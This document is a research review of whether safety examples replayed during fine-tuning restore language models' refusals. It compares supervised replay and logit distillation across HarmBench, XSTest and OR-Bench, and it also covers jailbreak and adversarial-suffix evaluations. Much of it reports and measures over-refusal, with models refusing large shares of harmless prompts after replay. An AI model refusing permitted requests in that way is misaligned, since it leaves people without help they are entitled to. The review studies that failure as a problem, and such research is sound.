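# Does replayed safety training generalize beyond the rehearsed examples?

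## Safety replay and four explanations of how it could work

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by scoring every possible next token. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then train it again to behave as an assistant. Part of this later training teaches the model to refuse requests such as those for a phishing email or a recipe for explosives, usually with an apology and sometimes with a reason.

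Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on medical questions, and a software firm might fine-tune one on its own code. Each example pairs a request with the desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that answer more likely.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open chat model, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test set before the fine-tuning and 75.4% afterwards. The training was harsh enough that the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell, from 68.6%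 to 55.0%. With LoRA, a gentler method that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, the model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) offered two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. One is forgetting, because the new data don't reward refusal and training can overwrite whatever produced it. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since the new data reward doing what the user asks. Other researchers have attributed the damage to a few examples that happen to push the weights against safety. Guo and colleagues tested that idea by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of the requests, compared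 with 76.2% for a random 100, so conflicting examples make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it.

Safety replay, or rehearsal, is a common remedy. The developer mixes safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, into the new training data. The fixed set of examples that training keeps reusing is called the replay buffer. The practice spread after *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a few hundred such examples made models safer. Replay matters more when a developer fine-tunes on several tasks in a row. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) found that safety eroded in every task order tested.

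Guo and colleagues trained their damaged models on ten safety examples, and the share of harmful answers dropped to 0%. Ten examples cannot cover everything a model should refuse, so the models must have learned something more general. There are several possible explanations of what they learned.

### Four things a model could learn

Guo and colleagues use a quantity that helps to keep the candidates apart. At the first token of the answer, take the highest score among tokens that open a refusal (the set $R$) and subtract the highest score among tokens that open a compliant answer (the set $C$):

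$$m(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in C} z_t(x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$. When the margin $m(x)$ is positive, the model is set to refuse. Replay raises the margin for the requests in the buffer because it trains on them. The explanations differ on which other requests also get a higher margin.

*Stored pairs.* In this explanation, the model memorizes the rehearsed requests and their answers, and the margin rises only for those requests. Qi and colleagues point out that large neural networks can fit almost any data, even examples with random labels, so such memorization is possible. The ten-example result counts against a strict version, since the test set held about 330 requests. A looser version, in which the model also refuses near-copies, is harder to rule out.

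In the *surface cues* explanation, the margin rises wherever a request contains words, phrases or formats that often accompany harm but don't make a request harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a prompt as the sum of two signals, its intent and its surface wording, and proposes that stock refusals become attached to the wording. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words trigger refusal.

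In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones with similar wording. They rewrote harmful training requests as harmless ones, for example changing a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded the harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original. The model was a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, which they trained to refuse again, giving harmless examples four fifths of the weight in training. After training, it refused 71.4% of the harmless versions, and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% at the three steps of rewording. Before training, all four figures were below 4%. Cue learning should produce this kind of decline, though 45.4% is still high for requests that have lost much of the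 original wording.

*General caution.* The margin rises by a similar amount for every request, so the model refuses harmful requests and also harmless ones that were already close to refusal. Xue and colleagues also saw something like this. When they trained the same model on refusals alone, it refused 96.4% of even the furthest rewordings. In another run they mixed in ordinary Alpaca examples, and the model refused 95.8% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, up from none before. Arithmetic shares hardly any vocabulary with crime, so cues about harm are a poor explanation for those refusals.

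Under the *recovery* explanation, the starting model (the safety-trained chat model before fine-tuning) could detect harmful requests and respond accordingly. Fine-tuning broke the link between detection and response, and replay repairs it. The margin then rises for every request that the starting model would have treated as harmful, whether or not the buffer contains anything like it.

Guo and colleagues favor an account of this kind. As part of their evidence, they brought refusals back without any training by forcing each answer to begin with an apology. This cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received only 256. They reason that an apology adds no knowledge about harm, so the knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. But an opening apology would probably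 make a model refuse more harmless requests too. They checked for side effects of retraining on safety examples with MMLU and two other question-answering tests, which are not designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The apology result therefore fits general caution about as well as it fits recovery.

Better evidence that recognition survives comes from studies that measure it separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined models' internal activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model refused. Fine-tuning that taught the models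 to accept harmful instructions barely changed the internal signal of harm. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also reduced refusal while detection of harm remained, in models that take sound as input. Recovery requires both that this signal survives and that replay makes use of it, because a model could keep the signal and still learn from the buffer only to refuse more.

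### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "answers" means that the model responds as it would have after the same fine-tuning without replay.

| Test request | Stored pairs | Surface cues | General caution | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of a rehearsed request | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Rewording of a rehearsed request | Answers | Refuses if the cues survive the rewording | Refuses | Refuses |
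| New harm category | Answers | Refuses if it shares words or format with the buffer | Refuses | Refuses if the starting model did |
| Another language | Answers | Mostly answers, since the cue words are gone | Refuses | Refuses if the starting model did in that language |
| Jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusal) | Answers | Answers if the disguise hides the cues | Refuses more often | Refuses about as often as the starting model did |
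| Harmless lookalike | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Answers if the starting model did |

The exact repeat can't distinguish between the explanations, because all of them predict a refusal. The predictions in the recovery column depend on how the starting model behaved, so recovery can explain safety only up to the starting model's level. If a jailbreak worked before the fine-tuning, recovery gives no reason to expect it to fail afterwards. If a model with replay ends up safer than the starting model, recovery alone cannot be the reason. Experiments that leave out the starting model's scores are therefore hard to use for telling the explanations apart.

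A model could do several of these at once. For example, it could recover much of its old judgment and also become somewhat more cautious, in which case the useful question is how much each change contributes to its behavior.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Most experiments report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The word "attack" is conventional, and the request may be a plain question. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado pair it with the over-refusal rate (ORR), the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses:

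$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests tested}}$$

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{\text{harmless requests that the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless requests tested}}$$

Lower is better for both. A person or, more often, a program judges which answers are harmful, and the choice of judge can change the result a great deal. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A rule that looks for refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, while the best language-model judge agreed with them 90.7% of the time. ASR figures from studies with different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

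In an invented example, a model is tested on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests that resemble them. Before fine-tuning, it answers 6 of the harmful requests and refuses 10 of the harmless ones. After fine-tuning without replay, it answers 70 of the harmful requests and refuses 3 of the harmless ones. Two developers then try replay, each with a different buffer.

| Model | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
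| Starting model | 6% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned without replay | 70% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned with replay, buffer A | 6% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned with replay, buffer B | 6% | 11% |

The two replay models have the same ASR, and by that measure both look fully repaired. The second column shows that buffer B restored something close to the starting model's judgment, as recovery predicts, while buffer A produced a model that refuses most things that look risky. In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a model would be perfectly harmless but completely useless.

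The over-refusal rate for buffer A can't distinguish surface cues from general caution, because both predict that the model will refuse harmless lookalikes. To separate them, the developer would also need to test harmless requests with nothing suspicious in them, such as recipes or sums. A model that learned surface cues would answer these, but a generally cautious model would refuse some of them.

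*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). A low attack success rate on its own is therefore some reason to suspect a high over-refusal rate.

### The test sets, and what "held out" means

Seven public collections supply most of the test requests, and one of them supplies training examples as well.

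- HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled, has 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, 400 of them text-only.
- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues in 2023, includes a widely used set of harmful instructions.
- HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from companies' usage policies, has 30 harmful instructions for each of 11 prohibited uses. It is the test behind the figures from Guo and colleagues above.
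- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing weeds, and 200 truly unsafe ones for contrast.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 prompts with responses. The prompts are harmful or harmless lookalikes, and either plain or in the style of a jailbreak.

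Researchers call a test held out when its requests did not appear in training. This definition is too loose for replay, because a request can be new in one respect and familiar in another. Suppose the buffer contains an English request for help breaking into a car. A different English question about stealing cars is a new prompt, but its category and probably its key words are already in the buffer. Refusing it would be evidence against strict storage and little else. The French translation of the original request is new only in language. An English request for a forged prescription belongs to a new category, but it may open with the same "write a step-by-step guide" as half the requests in the buffer, and a cue learner could refuse it because of that phrase. A test is therefore held out only with respect to what it changes, such as the prompt, wording, category or language, and it can rule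 out only explanations that depend on that feature.

Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers to tune a defense on HarmBench's test behaviors or on behaviors with the same meaning, so a paraphrase does not count as new. The collections also overlap, so good results on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are less than three independent confirmations. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviors from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. A good result on one set also does not guarantee a good result on another. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuned models that behaved safely on AdvBench but still complied with other plainly harmful instructions.

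A harm category missing from the replay buffer may well have been in the starting model's original safety training, which developers seldom publish in full, so a test on that category may also not be new to the model. When replay restores refusal there, the replayed examples may only have brought back behavior the model learned earlier, rather than taught it something that generalized to that category.

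## Five hundred replayed examples across three successive tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two models on three unrelated tasks in a row, replaying the same 500 safety examples in every round, and measured harmful answers and over-refusal at the end. They also compared two ways of learning from the replayed examples. One kept the models close to their original behavior, while the other made Mistral in particular refuse far more than it ever had.

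### The models, the tasks and the buffer

The two main models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, open chat models with about seven and eight billion weights. They make a useful pair because they behaved so differently before any fine-tuning. Mistral gave harmful answers to 52.1% of 240 HarmBench requests, and Llama to 5.8%. Llama also refused many more harmless requests, rejecting 72.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard compared with Mistral's 13.0%. High refusal rates are normal on OR-Bench-hard because Cui and colleagues built this subset of OR-Bench from safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

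The tasks were writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each had 5,000 training examples, which the model saw three times. The researchers used LoRA and merged each task's add-on matrices into the model before starting the next. Without replay, ASR rose by 5.8 to 24.2 percentage points for Mistral and by 13.8 to 46.2 for Llama across the six possible task orders. A task did more damage in some positions than in others. Llama's ASR rose only to 10.4% after the science questions when it learned them first, but averaged 47.7% after them when it learned them last. Training on three successive portions of code data also raised ASR, by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so the damage did not depend on the tasks being different.

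The replay buffer held 350 harmful and 150 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Each round trained the model on all 500 along with 5,000 task examples, so about one in eleven training examples was for safety. The harmful prompts were direct requests, each paired with a refusal. The harmless ones looked like jailbreaks but asked for nothing dangerous, and each was paired with a helpful answer. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, GPT-3.5 wrote both the refusals and the helpful answers.

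Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also filtered the buffer. They ran the candidate prompts through the starting model and kept only harmful requests it already refused and harmless prompts it already answered. The wording of the buffer's responses was therefore new to the model, but no example corrected its choice to refuse or answer.

### Two ways to learn from one buffer

The training minimizes a loss with three terms:

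$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model in training, which gives a score to every possible next token. The first term is the cross-entropy (CE) on the new task, with prompts $X$ and desired answers $Y$. It is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the desired answer. The second term, supervised replay, applies the same loss to the buffer's prompts $X_r$ and their written answers $Y_r$. The third term, logit distillation, takes the mean squared error (MSE) between the model's scores on the buffer and $Z_r$, the scores that the starting model gave at the same points in the same written answers. This error is averaged over all answer positions and all tokens in the vocabulary.

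The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are either 0 or 1, which gives four kinds of training:

| | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | No replay | Supervised replay |
| $\alpha = 1$ | Logit distillation | Both |

Suppose a written refusal opens with "I", and the starting model gives that token a probability of 80%. Supervised replay keeps pushing the probability towards 100%. Distillation trains the new model to match the starting model's scores, so it corrects the new model for becoming either more or less likely to refuse. Supervised replay therefore raises the refusal margin $m(x)$ on rehearsed requests for as long as training continues, while distillation pulls it back towards its starting value.

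The third term comes from *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for networks that learn one task after another. The method stores a network's raw scores because converting them into probabilities discards information. A second version adds the correct labels, since stored scores can carry a bias from earlier training. In safety training, likewise, if the starting model answers half of all harmful requests, its scores are a poor guide to refusal, and training on written refusals can make it refuse more often than it did at the start.

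Replay also changed incidental details of training, such as how the trainer grouped examples and how many updates it made per task (1,032 instead of 936). To measure the effect of these changes, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the replay procedure with both replay loss terms switched off. Average ASR moved by at most 3.3 points and average over-refusal by at most 2.9, so the large differences below come from the loss terms.

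### Harmful answers and over-refusal after the third task

The figures in the next table are averages over three task orders, two of which end with the damaging science questions. The last column is the author's own calculation from those averages, and it gives the share of lost refusal that replay recovered:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{ASR without replay} - \text{ASR with replay}}{\text{ASR without replay} - \text{starting ASR}}$$

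A value of 0 means replay had no effect, and 1 means the model ended exactly as safe as it began. Values well above 1 mean replay added more refusal than the model had lost.

| Model | Training | HarmBench ASR | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench-hard over-refusal | Recovered share (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | |
| | No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0 |
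| | Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 3.92 |
| | Logit distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 1.31 |
| | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 3.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% | |
| | No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 0 |
| | Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% | 1.14 |
| | Logit distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% | 1.03 |
| | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% | 1.14 |

With supervised replay, Mistral gave harmful answers to only two or three of the 240 requests, down from about 125 before fine-tuning. The buffer contained only requests that it already refused, yet training on them led it to refuse many others that it used to answer. Memorizing the stored pairs or recovering its original safety behavior would not be enough to explain this. The model learned a broader tendency to refuse, which also affected harmless prompts. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose to about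 five times the starting level.

The distillation results fit the recovery explanation much better. Both models ended near their starting ASR and, on the whole, near their starting over-refusal rates. This was more striking in Llama, where fine-tuning without replay cut refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 72.4% to 11.1%, which many users would count as an improvement, while distillation kept them at 74.9%. So distillation preserved the starting model's faults along with its safety. The distilled models were also the closest to the starting ones in the same study's measurements of internal activations.

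The distilled Mistral answers 46.7% of harmful requests, a rate similar to the starting model's, but the two models may refuse different requests. "Recovered" is also slightly imprecise, because replay ran alongside the task training and may have prevented much of the loss rather than reversed it.

The recovered share can't exceed the value at which ASR reaches zero, which is 3.98 for Mistral and 1.18 for Llama. Supervised replay comes close to that ceiling on both models, so HarmBench could not have measured a much larger change, and Llama's 1.14 doesn't show that its judgment stayed near the starting model's. On XSTest, where a larger change was measurable, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. The share is also unstable when little safety was lost. For Mistral trained with both terms, it is 2.9 in the order code, summaries, science, and 8.6 in the order science, summaries, code,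 where ASR without replay rose by only 5.8 points.

Combining supervised replay with distillation gave mixed results. On Llama, ASR stayed about as low as with supervised replay alone, and over-refusal on XSTest fell from 24.9% to 10.5%. On Mistral, over-refusal on XSTest also fell, but on OR-Bench-hard it only fell from 66.4% to 60.5%, and ASR rose from 1.0% to 7.1%. Adding supervised replay lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points without distillation and by 39.6 points with it. Part of this gap arises because distillation had already removed some of the harmful answers, so there were fewer left for supervised replay to remove.

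Whether supervised replay improved Mistral depends on how one weighs the two rates. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) uses a balanced score, which is the rate of correct refusals on harmful requests minus a chosen weight times the over-refusal rate. With a weight of 1 and 100% minus ASR as the refusal rate (again the author's calculation), Mistral's score rises from 43.1 to 71.0 when XSTest supplies the harmless prompts but falls slightly, from 34.9 to 32.6, when OR-Bench-hard does.

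Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, up from 9.8 at the start, and its summaries and science answers also stayed better than before fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at these scores would not notice that the model now refused two thirds of a set of harmless prompts. The scores do show that the model wasn't refusing everything, but they come from tasks it had just practiced, so they are little evidence of how it handles other harmless requests.

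The contrast held when the researchers repeated one task order with three random seeds. They also tried that order on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, which started with an ASR of 2.1% and an OR-Bench-hard over-refusal rate of 79.0%. Without replay, its ASR rose to 15.4%. With supervised replay, ASR fell to 1.2% but over-refusal rose to 91.6%. With distillation, they ended at 2.1% and 82.4%.

The comparison does not separate the kind of training signal from the source of the answers. Supervised replay trained the models on refusals written by GPT-3.5. *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes mixing in answers that the model itself generates, in place of its original safety data. In theory this should behave much like distillation, because cross-entropy on answers sampled from the starting model is lowest when the new model reproduces the starting model's probabilities. If self-written refusals led to less over-refusal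 than GPT-3.5's refusals on the same prompts, using GPT-3.5's answers would be part of the problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recorded the starting model's answers when they filtered the buffer, but didn't train on them.

### Other harmful requests, and a buffer with more harmless prompts

HarmBench was not the only test. The final models also answered 520 requests from AdvBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 320 from OR-Bench's toxic set:

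| Model | Training | AdvBench ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | OR-Bench-toxic ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 35.8% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| | No replay | 66.3% | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| | Supervised replay | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| | Logit distillation | 30.3% | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| | Both | 0.7% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| | No replay | 12.8% | 25.3% | 28.6% |
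| | Supervised replay | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| | Logit distillation | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| | Both | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% |

The rows for no replay and for both terms average six task orders, and the other two replay rows average three, so small differences between them mean little. The overall pattern is the same as on HarmBench. On every set, supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers, and distillation left the rate of harmful answers slightly below the starting model's. Replay ended above the starting level only for Llama with both terms on OR-Bench-toxic, by about two requests out of 320.

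The same automatic judge scored all four sets, and its developers had trained it specifically on HarmBench responses. No human checked it for errors here. Errors of a few points could easily affect the comparison between distillation and the starting model, but they could hardly explain a fall from 66.3% to zero.

In two task orders on Mistral, with both loss terms, the researchers tried a buffer of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. OR-Bench-hard over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while HarmBench ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. The harmless examples helped, but OR-Bench-hard over-refusal was still almost four times the starting rate. XSTest over-refusal barely changed, from 17.6% to 16.0% and 16.8%. More harmless examples might close the gap. Or these may have been the wrong kind, because harmless prompts written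 to look like jailbreaks give the model little practice with plain questions that only sound alarming.

### What the tests leave familiar

These tests hold out individual prompts and whole datasets, and others can use the released code that builds the buffer to check for overlap with the test sets. This is enough to rule out the possibility that the model only memorized the replayed prompt-response pairs.

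The harm categories in WildJailbreak and HarmBench, however, probably overlap heavily, because both lists draw on work by Weidinger and colleagues on the harms of language models. WildJailbreak's direct requests cover 13 risk categories. The HarmBench requests in this experiment cover six, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado dropped copyright violations. Mazeika and colleagues list those six as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and a general group that includes privacy violations. A model that had learned from 350 examples to refuse requests about hacking, drugs and fraud would do well on all four test sets.

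The harmful tests also use the same format as the buffer's harmful prompts, which are all direct requests. The buffer's harmless prompts all have the elaborate style of a jailbreak, so a model could fit the whole buffer with a rule such as "refuse short, risky-sounding requests and go along with complicated scenarios". A model with that rule would pass the harmful tests. It would also refuse many of the harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench-hard that merely sound risky, which is what happened. No result here shows that the models learned this rule, but the tests could not have exposed it because none of them put a harmful request inside a jailbreak.

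The harmful requests were also all in English, even though one of the three tasks was in German. The requests were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to adapt an attack to the models after training. The largest model had nine billion weights, and the buffer always held 500 examples from one source.

### Logit distillation from a safer teacher

A year earlier, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) had reported a far more favorable result for distillation in *Unforgotten Safety*. They fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on 5,000 GSM8K mathematics problems and measured average ASR on AdvBench, HEx-PHI and DirectHarm, another set of plainly harmful requests. ASR was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with distillation. For a code task, the figures were 46.4% and 0.5%. On Mistral-7B, ASR was 83.7% without distillation and 7.1% with it, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's distilled Mistral had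 an ASR of 46.7%.

The gap is too large to be explained by different test sets and judges, and the likely cause is the difference in teachers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado distilled from a released chat model that answered half of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Alssum and colleagues began with models that had no safety training and first trained them on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful and half harmless lookalikes. They distilled from this newly trained model's scores and drew the buffer from its training data. In both studies, the student seems to have ended up about as safe as its teacher on requests outside the buffer. Alssum and colleagues' results tables don't include the teacher's own ASR, so a recovered share can't be calculated from them.

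A stricter teacher also changes how distillation compares with supervised replay. Alssum and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment in which 10% of the user's data was harmful requests with harmful answers. ASR after the mathematics task was 2.3% with distillation and 5.8% with the ordinary mixing of safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues introduced. Distillation also gave a lower ASR on the other two tasks, though only slightly on one. This reverses the order that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found, but it doesn't contradict their explanation, because copying a teacher that already refuses nearly everything harmful doesn't make the model less safe.

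Buffer size mattered little in this setting. With 50 safety examples instead of 250, distillation left an ASR of 3.5% instead of 2.3%.

Over-refusal is harder to interpret. On the poisoned data, the distilled models refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts, averaged over XSTest and two OR-Bench sets, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety examples made the models more sensitive. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest another possibility, that the teacher already refused as many harmless prompts and the models learned this through distillation. The tables omit the teacher's over-refusal rate, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

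Some evidence supports the first reading. Alssum and colleagues also tested learning without forgetting, a method that stores no safety examples and keeps the model's internal activations on the task data close to the teacher's. After the mathematics task, it had an ASR of 2.7% and refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts. But its reported ASR is identical with and without poisoned data on all three tasks, which is odd and worth rechecking. Its ASR also jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share rose to 20%.

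### A run in which mixing worked less well

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran an experiment that looks much like Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's, but supervised mixing did much worse. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples per domain, three passes through the data, and the same LoRA size and peak learning rate as the other study. One comparison method mixed in 10% safety data, close to the other study's 9%. This data came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels.

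The safety score, where higher is better, averages refusal of HarmBench requests, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and lack of social bias on BBQ. It fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without protection and to 64.8 with mixed-in safety data. The recovered share on this score is 0.44 (author's calculation), and it is the same for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the other study, the recovered share for supervised replay never fell below 1.

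Some of the disagreement probably comes from the score. There is no obvious reason why training on refusal examples would make a model more truthful or less biased, so replay could restore refusal completely and still recover only part of an average like this one. But the other methods also do better on a test of refusal alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu attacked the final models with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimized to make a model comply. The model with mixed-in safety data refused 49.3% of the attacked requests, compared with 31.2% for the unprotected model and 78.4% for the model trained with their own method. The attack used only 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500, so a full-strength version would probably have succeeded more often. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran no such attack, and their near-zero ASR on plain requests gives little indication of how their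 models would have done under one.

The choice of safety data may matter even more. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) safety-trained base models on several prompt collections and varied how the safe answers were written. With BeaverTails prompts and the best of nine kinds of answer, the model still gave harmful answers to 35.1% of AdvBench requests, before any later fine-tuning. Mistral-7B trained on a different collection, SorryBench, gave harmful answers to 10.5%. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a similar contrast. A Llama-2-7B model trained on general instructions without refusals had a HarmBench ASR of 59.1%. Adding older public safety datasets, including one by many of the BeaverTails researchers, raised it to 66.0%, while adding WildJailbreak lowered it to 3.1%. These comparisons also differ in model or amount of data, so they don't isolate the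 effect of quality, but they make it plausible that 10% of one safety dataset protects a model much less than 9% of another.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the form of the answer affects how long safety lasts. When Mistral was trained to give one fixed refusal to every harmful request, its harmful rate rose from 23.9% to 86.5% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. When it was trained on answers that explained what was wrong with each request, the rate rose from 10.5% to 70.1%. Both models lost most of their safety, which is a reason to keep replaying examples during later training instead of relying on one round at the start.

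Even continued replay may not preserve safety indefinitely. Guo, Wu and Yiu extended their sequence to five domains and mixed fresh safety data into the training for each one, yet the model's safety score fell from 82.5 after the first domain to 73.8, 64.8, 57.2 and finally 50.9. Their own method ended at 81.6, but it relies little on replay. It mainly blocks weight changes in the directions that matter most for a set of safety examples, and adds a short round of replay only when refusal drops too far. In the three-domain runs, that replay contributed 1.5 points. The method also uses HarmBench prompts to determine when to intervene, so HarmBench is a less independent test for it than for plain mixing. The evaluation doesn't test over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the method increased it, as supervised replay did on Mistral.

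## One refusal example and the harm categories it never mentions

A buffer of 500 varied examples touches on most kinds of harm, so it is hard to tell whether replay also helps with kinds that the examples leave out. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged several chat models by fine-tuning, then trained each for ten passes on a single request and its refusal. This training comes after the damage, whereas replay usually runs alongside the new task. But it tests generalization more directly, because nearly all the test requests concern harms that the one example doesn't mention.

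### Damage and repair

The request was "How can I bypass system security checks?", and the answer was an apology and an instruction to follow security guidelines. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI's 330 requests before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B (v0.3) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
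| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 17.0% | 100.0% → 10.6% |
| Examples that recast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent" | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| GSM8K mathematics | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
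| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| GSM8K plus 100 harmful examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 10.0% |

The repair worked even when the damaging data included the same question with a harmful answer. It also worked on GPT-4.1, where ASR fell from 96.4% to 0.0%, but that repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

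Each model's final ASR depended on the model and hardly at all on how much damage the fine-tuning had done. Mistral finished between 15.5% and 22.8% in every run, whether the fine-tuning had pushed it to 29.4% or to 100%. Qwen finished between 9.1% and 11.6%. This is close to what we would expect if the repair only restored the models' original safety. Both models could have ended far below their starting ASR, as an earlier Mistral did after supervised replay, but they ended only slightly below it in every run. That small drop may mean the repair also added a little extra caution.

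The example was not a random one. Zhang, He and colleagues assembled 256 candidate refusals in eleven harm categories, with no overlap with the test sets, and searched for the candidate $i$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot|x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{task}}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_*(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot|x)\big)$$

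$\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_*$ is the model damaged by fine-tuning, and $\pi_i$ is the damaged model after training on candidate $i$. KL measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's. The search therefore selects an example that makes the model behave like the starting model on harmful requests and like the damaged model on the task. If the resulting model is close to the starting model, that is partly because the example was chosen to make it so.

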